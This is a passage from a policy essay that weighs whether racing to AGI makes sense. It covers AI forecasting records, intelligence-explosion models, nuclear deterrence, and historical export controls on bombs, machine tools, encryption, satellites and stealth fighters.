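Most forecasters expected the best model's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September. He cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

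Todd was scoring his own forecasts along with other people's, and many of the questions were about tests with checkable answers, the area where AI has improved most. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Their record is therefore a reason to move forecasts modestly earlier for abilities that tests can measure, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon AI will change anything outside the labs.

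### The strongest remaining doubts

The main doubt is whether AI can do work that is hard to check. Developers train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but they cannot do the same for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. METR included some work of this kind in its new tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

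Kapoor said he wasn't surprised, and the results fit his own experiment, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The gap between performance on these tasks and on easy-to-score ones is large, and nobody yet has a long enough record to say how quickly it might close.

OpenAI's uneven results raise a related doubt. Research combines many activities, and if AI made most of them almost instant, people would still have to spend time on the rest. An agent that scores 79% on one task and 25% on another may therefore speed up research much less than you would expect from its average score. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to handle nearly all of these activities, including deciding which experiments to run with limited computing power.

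AI that can do physical work or work inside institutions is further away still. METR's tests take place on computers, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts concern experts and white-collar work. Neither shows that AI can build a factory, run a hospital, or win the trust of the people who do. AGI, as most people define it, doesn't require robots, so slow progress in robotics would not refute a forecast of AGI in 2027. But that slow progress would matter a great deal to a government that hoped to turn AGI into weapons.

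Finally, definitions of AGI keep shifting, and people can choose one that suits their argument. They can use a weak definition to claim that AGI is already here. If they use one as demanding as Lindsay's, they can probably always find something AI can't do and claim that AGI is far away. Arguments about what AI can do would be easier to settle if people named a particular ability and a date.

### Which sceptical forecasts have failed

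| Sceptical claim | Status in December 2026 | What result by the end of 2028 would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI solving a great mathematical problem soon is "pure fantasy" (Marcus) | Failed | AI has already settled it |
| The best models reason shallowly (Horowitz and Kahn) | Failed in mathematics; doubtful as a general claim | Experts, without knowing who wrote what, rate AI's open-ended research as highly as good human research, or still reject it |
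| Models do badly with anything genuinely new (Farrell and Shalizi) | Failed in mathematics, open elsewhere | AI does or does not make important discoveries in fields where no program can check the answer |
| AGI is not imminent (Farrell) | Open, but much weaker than in 2025 | A leading lab can or cannot do without its human researchers and keep up its pace |
| AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Open | Fair contests against the best human forecasters, and controlled experiments on persuasion |
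| AI's effects will come slowly, however fast the models improve (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Open, and right so far about the wider economy | AI does or does not cause large, rapid changes in employment and output |
| The chance of AGI by 2041 is about zero (Lindsay) | Open, but far too confident | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would refute it; a failure to build one would leave it open |

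Some people who expected AGI soon have also forecast badly. The person close to DOGE who told Farrell to expect AGI by late 2026 was wrong by all but the weakest definitions. Pottinger and Amodei's date and the AI Futures Project's are both in 2027. If the labs still need human researchers at the end of 2028, those forecasts will have clearly failed, and people should be much less willing to accept a new date only a year or two away.

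For now, AGI before 2029 seems a serious possibility but not a safe assumption. The case for it rests on fast, well-measured progress at tasks with checkable answers, and on METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which other outsiders cannot properly examine. The main reason for doubt is that AI still has weak judgement. Repeating METR's experiment at the end of 2027 would be an early test of that weakness, because it would show whether METR's staff want to use any of the evaluations that AI designs.

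## Whether being first would be decisive

Even if AGI arrives before 2029, racing to it makes sense only if the country that gets there first keeps a large advantage. That country would start with better models than anyone else, but it would then have to use them to produce more useful work, and turn that work into power over other countries. It could have the best models and very little extra power, at least against a rival with nuclear weapons. Advocates of racing tend to treat the advantages in models, work and power as a single lead.

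### The research feedback loop

A small lead in models could grow quickly if AI sped up AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a possible feedback loop in which better AI adds to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better AI. They focus on software because a lab can put improved software to work almost immediately, while better chips usually take years. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

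The loop doesn't have to speed up, because ideas also get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out an equation that several recent studies have borrowed from economics:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. *λ* is at most 1 and accounts for wasted effort, since doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles their output. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *L* is compute multiplied by *A*, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If compute stays fixed, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

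Progress accelerates if *λ* is bigger than *β*. Suppose *λ* is 0.6. If *β* is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If *β* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer, so progress slows. Researchers usually quote the ratio *λ*/*β*, the "returns to research effort", which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

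Taken literally, the accelerating version of the equation implies that AI will reach infinite efficiency on a definite date. Ord points out that this can't happen if each cycle of the loop takes some minimum time, and training a frontier model can currently take three months or more. Progress could still become far faster than it is now before reaching that limit.

The loop is weaker today because AI does not yet do all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate its strength by multiplying three numbers: the returns to research effort (about 1), the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability (about 6.5 on their scale), and the effect of more capable AI on research. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product is above 1, so each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of AI ability,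 has to make research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 is about 0.15). They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising.

That conclusion is sensitive to the assumed returns to research effort. If they were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would be only about 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed does not settle the question either, because AI can double the speed of research without causing it to keep accelerating.

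### When compute holds research back

AI researchers, however clever, need chips to test their ideas. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson answers an objection from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch compared AI research to manufacturing, where extra workers achieve little without extra machines. Economists use a number, *ρ*, to measure how easily one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is 0, output has no ceiling. If *ρ* is negative, and thinking and compute are equally important, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips can never speed up progress by more than a factor of 2^(1/|*ρ*|).

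Epoch used a *ρ* of about −0.4, taken from American manufacturing. That puts the ceiling at about six times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Davidson thinks *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, which would put the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher.

He has several reasons. More efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous, and the manufacturing figures cover only extra workers. When Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster a lab would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one, the median guess was six times. The biggest training runs have also grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. Labs can therefore run fewer experiments near that size than they could a decade ago, yet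 algorithms have kept improving.

Davidson also objects that economists estimate *ρ* from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion might change it by a factor of thousands. This is a good criticism of Epoch's figure, but it also leaves his own with little evidence.

Direct evidence from AI labs on whether a shortage of compute would hold back research is inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers could substitute for compute. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of frontier AI models, the two became complements, which means a shortage of compute would hold research back.

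Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. A smaller acceleration is more likely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These are judgements based on uncertain models, but the case for racing doesn't depend on the most extreme outcome, because three years of progress in one could already make a short lead much more valuable. If limited compute slowed research, an explosion would be less likely, but the country with more chips could keep its lead more easily.

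### What a lead of a few months is worth

METR's time horizons give a way to put numbers on a lead in models. Suppose horizons double every *D* months, and the follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader. The leader has then had *L*/*D* more doublings, so its horizon is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the results are:

| Lead | Leader's horizon divided by follower's | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
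|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 18 months | 32 | 50 minutes |

If the feedback loop tripled the pace of progress, the doubling time would fall to 1.2 months, and a six-month lead would give a ratio of 32. Ord thinks this widening gap would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

But if the follower had enough chips, it would go through the same acceleration six months later and start to catch up as soon as the leader hit a limit. The feedback loop alone gives the leader a period of superiority, which may be short. To make it last, the leader would have to use that period to hold the follower back, perhaps by force.

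A ratio of 32 also doesn't mean 32 times as much military power. For example, finding a way into a well-defended network might take a skilled person 20 hours. If METR's curve applies, with *b* equal to 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 57% of the time and one with an 8.5-hour horizon 30% of the time. Two independent attempts would raise the weaker model's chance to 51%, though retrying would probably help less in practice because models often fail repeatedly at the same task. The ratio can also understate a lead, because one break-in that only the better model could manage might matter more than many ordinary ones.

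The gap in useful work may be quite different from the gap in time horizons. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve quickly at the first and slowly at the second. Even the narrow progress could stall. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Training then needs about half as much compute, and further work on that stage saves very little.

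*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes running more AI research on the same chips from shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do, two kinds of progress that many models combine. If research needs every task done, including those only people can do, only the second kind keeps human labour from limiting its pace.

### Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

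In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even nuclear deterrence. Besides finding submarines, he suggests, it might shut down whole armed forces by hacking, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of the roughly 300 missiles and drones that Iran launched at Israel in one attack, which he cites as a hint of what missile defence can already do.

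Submarines matter most, because they are the hardest nuclear forces to find. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 navies would have technology nobody had expected until the end of the century. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines and use them for decades, but in that scenario sensors could become good enough to find any of them before the last one made its first patrol.

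The political scientist James Fearon argues against such claims in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If it had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%. Even a superintelligence might not be able to give its government the real odds.

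The defender could also make the attack harder by building many decoys or, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, by moving them to a lake (Fearon mentions Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai). Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* Fearon draws on, thinks it may be impossible for any computer to combine the data from all the necessary sensors.

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs across borders, so they might also bring in small nuclear weapons. Hacking would be a poor substitute for a strike, because the victim could eventually repair its command systems, and could also disconnect the most important ones from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. Fearon admits he has no answer to an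 AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main concern in that case.

He makes a strong case that no sensible government could be confident that a disarming strike would succeed. His argument is weaker on timing, because countermeasures take months or years and a rapid intelligence explosion would leave the defender the least time to prepare them. Some of his countermeasures might be quicker, such as governments hiding nuclear bombs in each other's cities, but that would hardly make the world safer.

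Nuclear weapons don't deter everything. Fearon says they turn war from a contest of strength into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the stakes can win with weaker forces. AGI could still help a country take or defend territory that its opponent considered less than vital, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that uses AI to find and hit American forces in the region. He also accepts that a country could gain a great deal, at least briefly, if it alone had AI that could disable an enemy's communications while keeping its own safe.

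Chan and colleagues also single out cyberspace as a place where a modest military lead could become decisive. But they note that AI can speed up both attack and defence in mostly digital areas. A defender with a slightly older model might therefore keep up, though it would have to fix the flaws in its systems before the attacker found them.

### America's nuclear monopoly

The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945 and was the only country to have them until August 1949, but it gained surprisingly little from that lead. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied for almost a year. The bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the planes or invading Western Europe, but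 it did not make him give up the territory he already held.

One reason was that America had very few bombs. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg counts two at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. None of them was assembled, and putting one together took 39 men more than two days. American leaders were also reluctant to start an atomic war over anything less than a major attack.

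Fearon points out that the United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, and before nuclear weapons existed, it would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from invasion.

AGI might give its owner more leverage than the atomic bomb did. A government could use AI for a small, deniable cyberattack and then a larger one, whereas it can't use only part of an atomic bomb's force. It could also use AI to improve almost all its other weapons and to become rich enough to buy cooperation. And while the United States took years to build a large nuclear arsenal, a lab could copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it had.

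In other ways, America's position in 1945 was much better than an AI leader's is likely to be. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, while China has hundreds. America's monopoly lasted four years, even though Soviet spies stole the bomb's design, while leads in AI are mostly measured in months. Rivals might also try to sabotage the leader's project before it is finished, as TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* warns.

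Truman would not start an atomic war to force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe, so the American atomic monopoly is poor evidence that being first lets a country impose its will, though it doesn't prove that AGI would be equally disappointing. Advocates of racing rarely explain what the winner would demand. A president with AGI would have to be willing to threaten a nuclear power over something at least as important to it as Eastern Europe was to the Soviet Union.

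### Power through adoption

Countries can also gain power more slowly, by becoming richer and more productive. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise by widely adopting general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve work in many industries. In his account, it matters much less who invents these technologies or dominates the most glamorous new industry.

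Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through much of its manufacturing. In the 1980s Japan overtook America in memory chips and consumer electronics, but its economy never overtook America's, though many people expected it to. Ding's explanation is that the United States used computers across more of its economy. He gives much of the credit in such cases to education systems that trained many ordinary engineers, who mattered more than a few brilliant scientists.

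Evidence from 2026 fits his theory so far. American companies have the best models, but output per hour in US businesses rose by only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

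A study of programmers, whose work AI has changed more than most, helps to explain why. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

The gap makes sense if writing code is only part of producing software. If coding originally took about 36% of the work, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise releases only about 56% above their original level. A rival with a worse coding model could release more software by speeding up testing and review.

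The gains from AI may also go to whoever uses it best. Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, argues that the first company to build AGI will not keep most of the value, because competition will pass it to the businesses that adopt AI and then to their customers. In a study of 51 companies' use of AI that Graylin worked on, median productivity rose by 71% where AI agents worked alone and called on people when needed, but by 30% where people had to approve the work. The study attributed the differences in outcome to the organisation and "never the AI model". However, it covered only successful projects, and a company with access to AGI might face very different problems from one with a 2026 chatbot.

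That is also the main weakness in using the productivity figures against a race. They show that today's AI has not transformed the economy, but people still do the testing, planning and other work that limits output. AGI could do most of that work too. Companies might then adopt it much faster than they adopted electricity, especially if they could hire it like a remote worker instead of redesigning their offices around it. Ding's cases took decades, but none involved a technology that could help companies adopt it.

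Nuclear weapons make his theory harder to apply to military power. The United States built the bomb through a large, secret project, without having to spread nuclear technology through its economy. If AGI gave one government a weapon like that, slow adoption in the rest of its economy would offer its rivals little protection. A cyberweapon is the most plausible candidate, because new submarine sensors and missile defences would still need factories and years of testing. But a rival only a few months behind could soon build a similar cyberweapon.

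## How well past attempts to control technologies worked

Farrell suspects that future technologies will be hard to control. Governments have tried to control many technologies, and the results give some idea of how good that forecast is. Almost none of these controls lasted forever, but advocates such as Chhabra hope only for a few years' delay, so it matters how long each control lasted as well as why it ended.

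### The secret of the atomic bomb

After 1945 the United States tried to keep the atomic bomb to itself, mainly through secrecy. In 1946 Congress stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The two countries also tried to buy up the world's uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up, but it took four.

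The Soviet Union pursued the atomic bomb through its own research programme, spies inside the Manhattan Project, and the German scientists and facilities it captured at the end of the war (Gheorghe, *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, 2019). It also found more uranium than Groves, the project's director, expected. Historians often guess that spying saved a year or two, so even with perfect secrecy, the Soviet Union would probably have had a bomb by the early 1950s.

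Groves badly overestimated how well the United States could control the atomic bomb, but its monopoly still lasted four years, and leads in AI are usually much shorter. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that other developers would match Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws in software, within six to 18 months.

### Why only nine countries have nuclear weapons

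Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. By Gheorghe's count, seven got the bomb between 1945 and 1974 (about one every four years), two between 1975 and 1990 (about one every eight), and one between 1991 and 2014. Many people in the early Cold War had expected far more countries to have them.

Gheorghe gives much of the credit to control of supply. Companies and governments that sell nuclear technology compete for customers, so a buyer can play them off against each other to get better technology with fewer conditions. After India tested a bomb in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union increasingly worked together to restrict what suppliers could sell. Gheorghe expects supply controls to work best when one great power dominates the world and worst when there are several. Intense rivalry between the great powers makes control harder still.

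But other things changed at about the same time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power, came into force in 1970. American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb. The United States also used threats. In the mid-1970s it pressed France not to sell South Korea a plant for extracting plutonium, and warned South Korea that it was putting their alliance at risk. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these mattered most.

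R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, tried to find out how much supply controls contributed. He studied gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate the type of uranium a bomb needs. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025) quotes Kemp on how much easier enrichment became. America's early enrichment effort used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

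Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was once a real barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes that nearly any country could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could withhold. A plant using such centrifuges would also be very hard to detect.

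American officials had foreseen the problem. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist, had worked on centrifuges as a Soviet prisoner, and in early 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington to share what he knew, according to the National Security Archive. At the time, West Germany had the world's most extensive centrifuge programme and ran it openly, so American secrecy would achieve little on its own. In 1960 the United States reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the work secret. The Commission's chairman, John McCone, knew that this might fail but thought it was "worth trying". The secrecy held for about 15 years before A. Q. Khan stole the technology for Pakistan, and it later spread to Iran.

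Many countries can build centrifuges but few have bombs, so something other than a lack of technology must explain the difference. Italy and Sweden, for example, both developed centrifuges but didn't go on to build bombs. Kemp thinks most countries in that position would rather keep good relations with the United States and its allies than have a weapon they don't urgently need, and that the widespread condemnation of nuclear weapons also discourages them. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) also finds that countries able to make bomb material have tended to delay building weapons or never build them. *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (Petrovics 2018) analysed data from 1945 to 2012 and found that the most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage a weapons programme than to end one. It recommends reducing a country's demand for nuclear weapons rather than its ability to build them.

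Sometimes only force worked. A German company became a key supplier to Iraq's centrifuge programme, and David Albright, who had worked with nuclear inspectors in Iraq, said at a Wilson Center event that only the 1991 Gulf War had dealt with the problem.

Kemp may understate how much the controls still achieve. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all used Khan's stolen designs, which suggests that building a centrifuge without help was harder, or at least slower, than he implies. Libya failed even with the designs, which Kemp himself attributes to its inability to run a research programme. In *Beyond Nonproliferation*, which covers missiles as well as other weapons, Ellis (2001) notes that controls can slow a programme or make it more expensive even when they don't stop it. Supply controls probably delayed the spread of nuclear weapons by perhaps two or three decades, and since then politics has been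 the main limit on it.

The nuclear record is less encouraging for a race strategy than the small number of nuclear powers suggests. Efforts to stop the spread of the bomb succeeded mostly when the two superpowers worked together to keep it from smaller countries, and neither could stop the other from having it. China tested a bomb in 1964 and, as McGuire points out on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Denying AI to China is more like denying the bomb to the Soviet Union than to Libya. Most countries also had no great need for nuclear weapons, whereas nearly every country and company wants better AI.

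### CoCom and the quiet submarines

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, eventually 17 of them, agreed on lists of goods to restrict, such as computers, machine tools and electronics, and each could veto exceptions. CoCom lasted until 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed.

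The allies struggled throughout to agree on export controls. During the Korean War they adopted stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union, but Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957. A National Academies study describes a ten-year dispute over which computers to keep from the Soviet military. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* says the controls were effective partly because the two blocs traded little. Western firms that obeyed the controls usually gave up few sales, whereas American chip companies stand to lose far more in China.

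The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began with stolen information. Propeller noise can reveal a submarine's location, and the US Navy had learned to make much quieter propellers. The spy John Walker's ring helped the Soviet Union find out how to make them. But Soviet factories couldn't use the information because they had no milling machines accurate enough to cut the metal, as Gilli and Gilli explain in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019).

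In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools it lacked, despite a CoCom ban on selling those with three or more independent axes. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case*, both companies got their governments' approval by understating what they were selling. Norway listed its part of the shipment as spare parts for a civilian facility, while Japan registered the machines as older models that the rules didn't cover, as ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* recounts. The suppliers kept fine-tuning the software at the Soviet facilities until 1984. By one account, the Pentagon first suspected a breach when it realised that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

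The Soviet navy had already begun to quieten its submarines before the machines arrived, so the sale was only part of the cause. Still, both sides of the present argument can use the case. Control of one physical tool had kept stolen knowledge from being much use, which is what advocates of chip controls hope for. But two companies in friendly countries ended that protection by selling the machines under false paperwork, and the United States found out too late to prevent the damage.

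CoCom's overall effect is hard to judge. Soviet computing stayed years behind for most of the Cold War, and CoCom probably widened that gap, but the gap would have existed without it. Central planning was bad for innovation, and the decision to copy IBM's machines left Soviet engineers reproducing designs that America was already replacing.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. They could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, so some sold a weaker version abroad.

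A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. Trying every 128-bit key would take 2^88 times as long as trying every 40-bit key, which no computer could manage. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days using borrowed computers. The government later let companies export 56-bit encryption, which has 65,536 times as many keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

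Meanwhile, strong encryption had spread beyond the United States. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Because the export rules did not cover printed books, supporters published the program's code on paper, and people abroad scanned it into computers. A federal court ruled that source code was a form of speech, foreign companies sold their own encryption products, and online shops needed strong encryption. In January 2000 the government lifted most restrictions on ordinary commercial products.

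The controls did leave many foreign users with weak encryption for much of the decade, because it came with their software, and American intelligence agencies could presumably read more of their messages. But anyone determined to hide something could get a strong program free. In 2015, long after the policy ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, which attackers could use to spy on Americans as well.

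A government that tried to restrict algorithms or model weights would face some of the same difficulties. McGuire acknowledges that rules on open-weight models would raise free speech questions. But running a frontier model takes many chips, while anyone with a home computer could use PGP.

### Satellites

Satellites are large, expensive and easy to see, which might make them easier to control. In 1995 and 1996 Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate the accidents, and a congressional committee later concluded that China had learned things that could improve its missiles. From 1999 Congress applied the same export rules to commercial satellites as to weapons. Even a minor component for a close ally could need a licence from the State Department.

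The rules largely achieved their narrowest aim, because American satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets. But a European manufacturer designed satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several. American companies lost a substantial share of the world market, although estimates of the loss vary and demand was also weak after the technology crash of 2000. Small suppliers suffered especially badly, because they had to pay for lawyers and paperwork out of much lower sales.

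Congress allowed the controls to be relaxed in early 2013, and the following year officials moved most commercial satellites to a less strict list but kept the ban on China. By then China was building and exporting its own satellites, and it has since completed a global navigation system and a space station. Brookings cites work by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies showing that badly designed export controls have often made it harder to keep a technological advantage. The satellite controls fit that description well, because several allies could also make satellites and the United States did not get them to adopt equally strict rules.

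### Stolen designs and the Chinese stealth fighter

The best evidence against Farrell's view is a case in which secrecy failed but the leading country kept its lead. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compare two attempts to copy a rival's best weapon. In one, Germany tried to match the British battleship Dreadnought, which made every existing battleship obsolete when it was launched in 1906. Germany had little experience building modern warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design, but it caught up within three to five years, partly by using skills from its civilian steel and chemical industries.

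China had much more help in copying the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for stealth aircraft. It also obtained an American stealth plane that had crashed in Serbia, hired former engineers from Western companies, and bought Russian engines to study. Yet its stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service only in 2017, about 20 years after work began, and Gilli and Gilli judged that it was still inferior. China had spent about $22 billion developing engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 still wasn't ready. Each J-20 cost an estimated $100–120 million, only about 16–30% less than an F-22.

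Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each one can interfere with others. The F-22 runs on 1.7 million lines of code. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can ruin a stealth aircraft's ability to avoid radar. To copy such a machine, a country needs specialised laboratories, tools and workers that a civilian industry can't provide. It also needs tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and can't fully write down. This knowledge is now spread among thousands of engineers, so one spy or defector can pass on only a little of it.

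Even a country that invented something can lose the ability to make it. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. In 2017, the Air Force looked into building more F-22s, six years after production had stopped. Restarting production would have cost $10 billion.

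The Gillis' cases don't show that China gained little from copying in general. James Lewis's testimony, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it from espionage. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology with most of its armed forces' current capabilities. China has also built hundreds of J-20s since the Gillis wrote, and now fits them with Chinese engines. But according to the defence news site 19FortyFive, analysts still doubt that the plane matches American stealth fighters. Twelve years passed between the F-22 and any Chinese equivalent, much longer than the delay advocates of chip controls want.

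This is strong evidence that a lead in complex hardware can last, but weaker evidence for export controls, because the difficulty of the work seems to have held China back more than any law did. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that governments impose legal restrictions because technological barriers aren't high enough by themselves. Legal restrictions can also make those barriers harder to overcome, since a country that has to make its own engines because nobody will sell it the best ones must learn all the tacit skills from the beginning.

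Gilli and Gilli expected AI to be hard for armed forces to exploit for the same reasons, and thought it could only add to human intuition, not replace it. AGI might change that. If an AI could do the work of experienced engineers, a country that had it would need fewer of its own, though it would still need factories and tests.

### What makes a technology controllable

These cases suggest that a government can more easily keep a technology from its rivals when making it requires scarce physical inputs, as quiet propellers required precise milling machines, and when few suppliers can provide those inputs. It also helps if the facilities are easy to see, unlike a centrifuge plant the size of a cafeteria, and if the work depends on tacit skill, as it does for jet engines. Finally, it helps if the suppliers agree to refuse the same customers, which they didn't do for satellites.

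The three main things that an American race strategy tries to protect meet these conditions very unevenly:

| Condition | Advanced chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Strong: chipmaking needs extremely specialised machines | Weak: copying a file costs almost nothing, though running a large model takes chips | Weak: an idea needs no materials, though testing it takes chips |
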